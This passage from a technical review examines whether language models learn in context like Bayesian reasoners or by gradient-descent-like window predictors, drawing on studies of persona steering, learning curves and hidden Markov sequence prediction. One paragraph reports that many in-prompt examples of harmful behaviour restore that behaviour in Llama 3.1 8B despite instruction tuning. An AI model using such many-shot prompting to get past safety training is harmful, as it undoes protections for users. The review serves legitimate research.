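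The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the concept to become more likely than not. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the number is 16. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces it to 9, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 25.

The main tests used five personalities, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a given statement, with answers that matched the personality. Bigelow and colleagues computed the steering vector by subtracting the average activations for answers that didn't match from the average for answers that did. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen, Gemma and a larger Llama model gave similar results. For personalities the models already tended to adopt, the correlation was 0.87.

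On sentiment classification with permuted labels, the correlation was 0.96. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model Krishna Kumar tested with eight examples, eventually used the permuted labels, but it needed many more examples than it did for the personalities.

These are good results for a formula with four fitted numbers per task, because the same four must cover many combinations of prompt length and steering strength. They support the claim that the effects of examples and steering add up in log odds. But the held-out data came from the same tasks as the fitted data, so the study doesn't show that the formula can predict results on a new task. The fit is also limited to averages over prompts and to moderate steering, since strong steering pushed the answers towards 50%.

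Bigelow and colleagues take the exponent 1 − α from Wurgaft and colleagues' theory of training, not from Bayes' theorem, which would give α = 0 for equally informative, independent examples. They apply the exponent to prompts, where earlier work had found a similar power law. With α = 0.5, the hundredth example adds a twentieth as much as the first. A Bayesian might discount examples that repeat similar information, but the formula's discount isn't derived from how similar the examples are.

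### Sudden changes in coin sequences

In an earlier study, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) investigated whether models average over hypotheses or choose the most probable one. They showed GPT-3.5 models sequences of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads-tails-tails. The models continued the sequence seemingly at random when given few flips, but shifted sharply to repeating the pattern when given more. When asked whether a sequence was random, GPT-3.5 also switched abruptly from being confident that it was to being confident that it wasn't.

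The paper argues that averaging over hypotheses would produce gradual change, so these sharp changes are evidence that models choose a single hypothesis. But averaging can also produce changes that look sudden, as in the example with two hidden concepts. A repeating pattern predicts each flip with certainty, while a fair coin gives it a probability of 1/2, so the probability of the pattern rises from 10% to 90% in six or seven flips. The later formula for personalities also produces S-shaped curves from an ordinary posterior, without choosing a single hypothesis.

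### Tests of the account or fits to curves

A good fit is evidence for the Bayesian account only if other accounts fit worse. Arora and colleagues found that their Bayesian formula predicted the rest of a curve best on artificial documents. They also compared it with other curves on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that the results are compatible with the Bayesian account, but don't claim to prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

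In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples of that behaviour in the prompt still brought it back. Arora and colleagues infer that the tuning changed the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them. They observed the behaviour return, but the split between prior and knowledge depends on the Bayesian formula, and a logistic curve without that split fits the results from these models just as well.

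Gradient descent can also produce S-shaped curves. Suppose the implicit model has a single weight, the log odds of the answer that fits the personality. The weight starts at −4, and gradient descent updates it to reduce the log loss on the examples, with a learning rate of 0.5. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those from the Bayesian formula for b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.

| Examples | Bayesian formula | One step on the summed loss | One step on the average loss | One step per example |
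|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 12% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| 8 | 50% | 48% | 3% | 38% |
| 16 | 98% | 98% | 3% | 76% |
| 32 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 3% | 91% |

A single gradient step on the summed loss predicts almost the same curve as the Bayesian formula, because each example adds nearly the same amount to the log odds in both. A step on the average loss doesn't accumulate evidence, so the observed curves rule out that version. One step per example gives an S-shaped curve that approaches its maximum more slowly, because each step shrinks as the answer becomes more probable.

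Because its exponent is free, the Bayesian formula can also closely match this slower curve, which assumes one step per example. With γ = 1.17 and α = 0.5, the formula gives 2%, 16%, 33%, 66% and 93% at the five prompt lengths. These values have a correlation of 0.99 with the slower curve, so correlations of 0.98 aren't enough to distinguish the two.

Steering could better distinguish the Bayesian and gradient descent explanations. In the Bayesian formula, steering of a given strength adds the same amount to the log odds at every prompt length. If steering instead changes the starting weight of an implicit model that takes one gradient descent step per example, its effect on the log odds fades as the model fits the examples. By the time the probability of the answer reaches 90%, about a tenth of the original shift remains. An experimenter would have to compare log odds, because the difference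 is hard to see in probabilities near 100%. They would also have to steer before the layers that do the fitting, because steering after those layers would add a constant to the log odds under either explanation.

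## Which algorithm language models use to predict hidden Markov sequences

Learning curves alone could not distinguish the Bayesian formula from one version of gradient descent. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with several algorithms at once, then looked for those algorithms in the models' activations. This is a different group from the Dai and colleagues who compared prompting with fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues had used hidden Markov models to generate training documents, but here a hidden Markov model generates the prompt, a long string of abstract symbols, and the language model has to predict the next symbol.

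The study covered 12 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, without fine-tuning. The researchers built 75 hidden Markov models, each with four hidden states and two, four or eight possible symbols. They varied how randomly the state changes and how noisily the symbols reveal it, at five levels each. For each hidden Markov model, they generated 4,096 sequences and tested predictions after 4 to 4,096 symbols. They ignored any probability a language model gave to tokens other than the symbols and rescaled the rest to add up to one.

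### The candidate algorithms

| Candidate | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Forward recursion | Knows the true hidden Markov model and updates the probability of each hidden state after every symbol |
| Baum–Welch | Knows only the number of hidden states; estimates the rest by expectation-maximisation, then uses the forward recursion |
| Spectral estimation | Counts single symbols, pairs and triples, turns the counts into one matrix per symbol, and multiplies a running state vector by these matrices |
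| Linear window | Adds up a separate contribution from each of the last n symbols |
| Nonlinear window | Learns a separate prediction for every combination of the last n symbols |

With four symbols and a window of four, the linear predictor has 16 inputs and the nonlinear one has 256. The linear predictor needs less data, but it can't learn a rule such as "A follows two equal symbols and B follows two different ones", because it only adds up a separate contribution from each symbol, and no such sum can express that rule. The researchers fitted the linear predictor by ridge regression, by online gradient descent on squared error, and by online gradient descent on log loss.

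The forward recursion gives the Bayes-optimal prediction when the hidden Markov model is known, but a language model isn't given that information. A Bayesian predictor without it would average over many possible hidden Markov models, and on short prompts it would also predict less accurately than the forward recursion. The candidate algorithms don't include this predictor, so a gap between a language model and the forward recursion is not in itself evidence against the Bayesian account.

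### Near-optimal predictions without a single match

As the context grew, the language models' predictions generally approached those of the forward recursion, most consistently for the Qwen models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found a similar pattern across 234 hidden Markov models. It counted a language model as converged when its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the reference accuracy and at least 95% of it. Convergence was reliable when the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden state soon lost its dependence on earlier states (fast mixing).

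The 2025 paper used the Viterbi algorithm as its reference. Viterbi finds the single most probable path of hidden states and predicts from the last state in that path, which is not quite optimal. Suppose the current state is A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise, and a certain symbol comes next with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. If Viterbi's path ends in A, it gives the symbol a probability of 0.9, while the forward recursion averages over both states and gives 0.58. The 2026 paper therefore uses a better reference.

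Some models failed to converge. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at 4,096 symbols, and the OLMo models got worse from about 1,024 onward. Most models also failed on the easiest case, a single repeated symbol. Counting symbols would solve this case, so Dai and colleagues suspect the failure is a side effect of pretraining on natural language.

No candidate algorithm matched the language models in every setting and at every context length. Baum–Welch was the easiest to exclude, because it predicted well from very short contexts, where the language models were still poor. But it was given the number of hidden states and produces a single set of estimates, so excluding it doesn't exclude Bayesian averaging. Spectral estimation tended to get worse before it improved, because counts of triples are unreliable in short sequences.

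The window predictors improved gradually, as the language models did. The versions with log loss and ridge regression reached the language models' performance, but the linear predictor trained by gradient descent on squared error never did.

### How a transformer could fit a window predictor

Dai and colleagues prove that a transformer can train the nonlinear window predictor by gradient descent in its forward pass. First, attention gathers the last n symbols at each position. For each earlier window, the network then counts the symbols that match the current window, subtracts n − 1 and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 1 for a complete match and 0 otherwise. Attention then counts how often each symbol followed a matching window, and each further layer uses these counts to take one gradient step. Only the weights for the current combination of symbols affect the prediction, so the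 network can ignore the others.

For example, suppose a prompt ends in AB, and AB has occurred four times before, followed by A three times and by B once. Both symbols start with a score of zero, so each has a probability of 50%. A gradient step on the log loss changes each score by

step size × (observed count − 4 × predicted probability),

which is the step size times +1 for A and −1 for B. With a step size of 0.35, the probability of A rises to 67% after one step and 72% after two. It eventually approaches 75%, the observed share.

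The add-one rule also gives 67%, from (3 + 1)/(4 + 2). Ridge regression with a penalty of 2 gives fitted values of 3/6 and 1/6, and raising both equally until they add up to one gives 2/3 and 1/3. So one gradient step, ridge regression and smoothed counting can all produce the same number. This number is also the posterior predictive probability for a Bayesian who believes that only the last two symbols matter and has a uniform prior over what follows each pair.

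That belief is wrong for most hidden Markov models, because older symbols also carry information about the current state. Dai and colleagues prove that the optimal prediction is linear in the nonlinear window's inputs, but the matrix in their proof depends on what came before the window and so can change at every step, while a fitted predictor has to use one matrix throughout. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the mixing rate, the factor by which an old state's influence is multiplied at each step if no symbols are observed. After four steps, about 66% of that influence remains at a rate of 0.9, but only 6% at a rate of 0.5.

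The researchers also describe a transformer that runs the spectral method, so their proofs don't show which algorithm a transformer learns. To find out, they trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on sequences from a single hidden Markov model. Its attention fell mostly on the last six symbols. Its outputs matched the nonlinear window predictor almost perfectly, while its activations just after attention fitted the linear inputs better. This suggests that attention collects the symbols and the feed-forward network combines them. However, this transformer could store the hidden Markov model in its weights, so the result is evidence about the architecture and not about in-context learning.

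The link between gradient steps and Bayesian prediction is more exact in a related task. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) generated each symbol from one of the last m symbols, chosen at random. The probabilities of choosing each position differ between sequences, so the network must infer them from the prompt. D'Angelo and Flammarion showed that a three-layer transformer can carry out one step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to probabilities, and that small trained transformers closely match this construction. They also proved that the step approximates the Bayesian answer to first order.

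A gradient procedure that matches Bayesian inference only to first order can be nearly Bayesian on weak evidence but badly overconfident on strong evidence. For example, suppose m = 2, there are two symbols, and the rule copies the chosen symbol with probability 0.8. If the new symbol equals the last one but not the one before, the posterior mean probability of choosing the last position rises from 50% to 60%, and one mirror-descent step with a learning rate of 1/3 gives 59.9%. After ten such observations, the posterior mean is 89%, but a single step with the same learning rate gives 98%.

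### Reading the activations and replacing them

Dai and colleagues examined the internals of a pretrained model with a method adapted from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on hidden Markov sequences and used linear regression on their activations to recover the belief state, which is the posterior over hidden states. The recovered beliefs formed the same fractal pattern as the exact ones. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

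Dai and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-1.7B, whose 28 layers use vectors with 2,048 entries. At each layer, they kept only the directions in which the activations varied most and used regression to estimate a candidate algorithm's belief or prediction from them. For a three-state hidden Markov model, 243 directions were enough to recover the exact belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward.

They then tested whether the model uses this information. They took 1,024 pairs of sequences that implied different beliefs, ran the model on one sequence from each pair, and changed its activation at the last position using the other. They replaced the whole vector, replaced only the main directions, or changed the vector just enough to make the regression read out the other belief. A change counted as successful if the model's top prediction became the one implied by the other sequence.

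Replacement worked throughout the network for sequences with fast mixing and clear symbols, where the last symbol nearly reveals the state. For sequences with slow mixing and noisy symbols, it failed in layers 0 to 2 even when the researchers replaced the whole vector, although the belief was already easy to decode in those layers.

A likely reason is that later layers can still attend to the original symbols at earlier positions and rebuild the original prediction. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Dai and colleagues left the last position alone and replaced activations at the four to six positions before it. The prediction often switched to that of the other sequence, especially with noisy symbols. Replacing activations at only one earlier position had little effect.

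Information can also be decodable simply because it is a by-product of the input. A bigram predictor uses only the last symbol, which is always present in the activations, so a regression can easily recover its prediction. Changing that prediction steered the model when symbols were clear but had almost no effect when they were noisy. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was present in the activations but did not reach the predictions. Even replacing the whole activation vector with the one from another sequence never produced the right prediction. At the final layer, this replacement gives the model's own output for the other sequence, so that output must have been wrong too.

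Successful interventions in late layers are weaker evidence about the model's algorithm than they seem. Replacing all the final-layer activations with those from another sequence makes the model output that sequence's prediction, whatever algorithm produced it. Smaller changes are more informative, but next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief about the hidden state, so changing that belief may only overwrite the prediction.

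### Window predictor or belief state

Changes towards the window predictor's output steered the model more effectively than changes towards any other candidate's output in both settings. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models do not perform optimal iterative inference but learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". The evidence for a finite window is fairly good. With slow mixing and noisy symbols, the model's predictions had converged to the linear window predictor's by 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral predictions still differed from the model's at 4,096. The steering result adds less evidence because the score measures agreement with each algorithm's own predictions, so an algorithm that predicts differently from the language model will score badly almost automatically.

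The evidence that the algorithm is "gradient-descent-like" is weaker. The main probes for the window predictor used weights fitted by ridge regression, which a network could reach by gradient steps or another method. The researchers decoded these weights from the activations, but they did not change them or look for a sequence of partly fitted weights across layers.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) interpret similar results in a more Bayesian way. They gave six language models 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, chosen partly because language models predict such sequences well. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be perfect). Changing the beliefs at the last ten positions shifted the predictions towards those the new beliefs implied, while substituting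 random beliefs did not. As in the other study, later layers undid changes made in early layers and restored the original prediction. They conclude that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction.

Their accuracy results are also compatible with a short window. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a predictor given the true hidden Markov model but only the last three to five symbols. Qwen's window may be longer than that, since it has to estimate the hidden Markov model and may use more symbols less efficiently. In most settings, Balcells and colleagues also found more information about the belief in the activations than a memory of one symbol would explain. But a belief computed from the last five or six symbols can be very close to one computed from the whole sequence, so decoding the belief doesn't show that the model updates a posterior step by step from the start of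 the prompt.

These models may therefore produce nearly Bayesian outputs by matching recent patterns, without explicitly updating a posterior over hidden states. The results also do not suggest that the models use one fixed optimiser, because the candidate algorithm that best matches them changes with the noise, the mixing rate and the length of the prompt.

This evidence all comes from small alphabets of abstract symbols, with at most 24 in the 2026 experiments by Dai and colleagues and two or three in those by Balcells and colleagues. Words, by contrast, carry meaning from pretraining, and a hidden state in prose could be a topic, a speaker's intention or a grammatical role. The closest test on natural data is in Dai and colleagues' 2025 paper, which used records of animals' choices. Given more than 1,000 trials, a language model predicted the choices of seven mice with 86.2% accuracy,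 compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had built around a hidden Markov model. On a harder task, in which rats had to track changing rewards, longer contexts barely helped. The researchers did not probe the language model's activations on either task.
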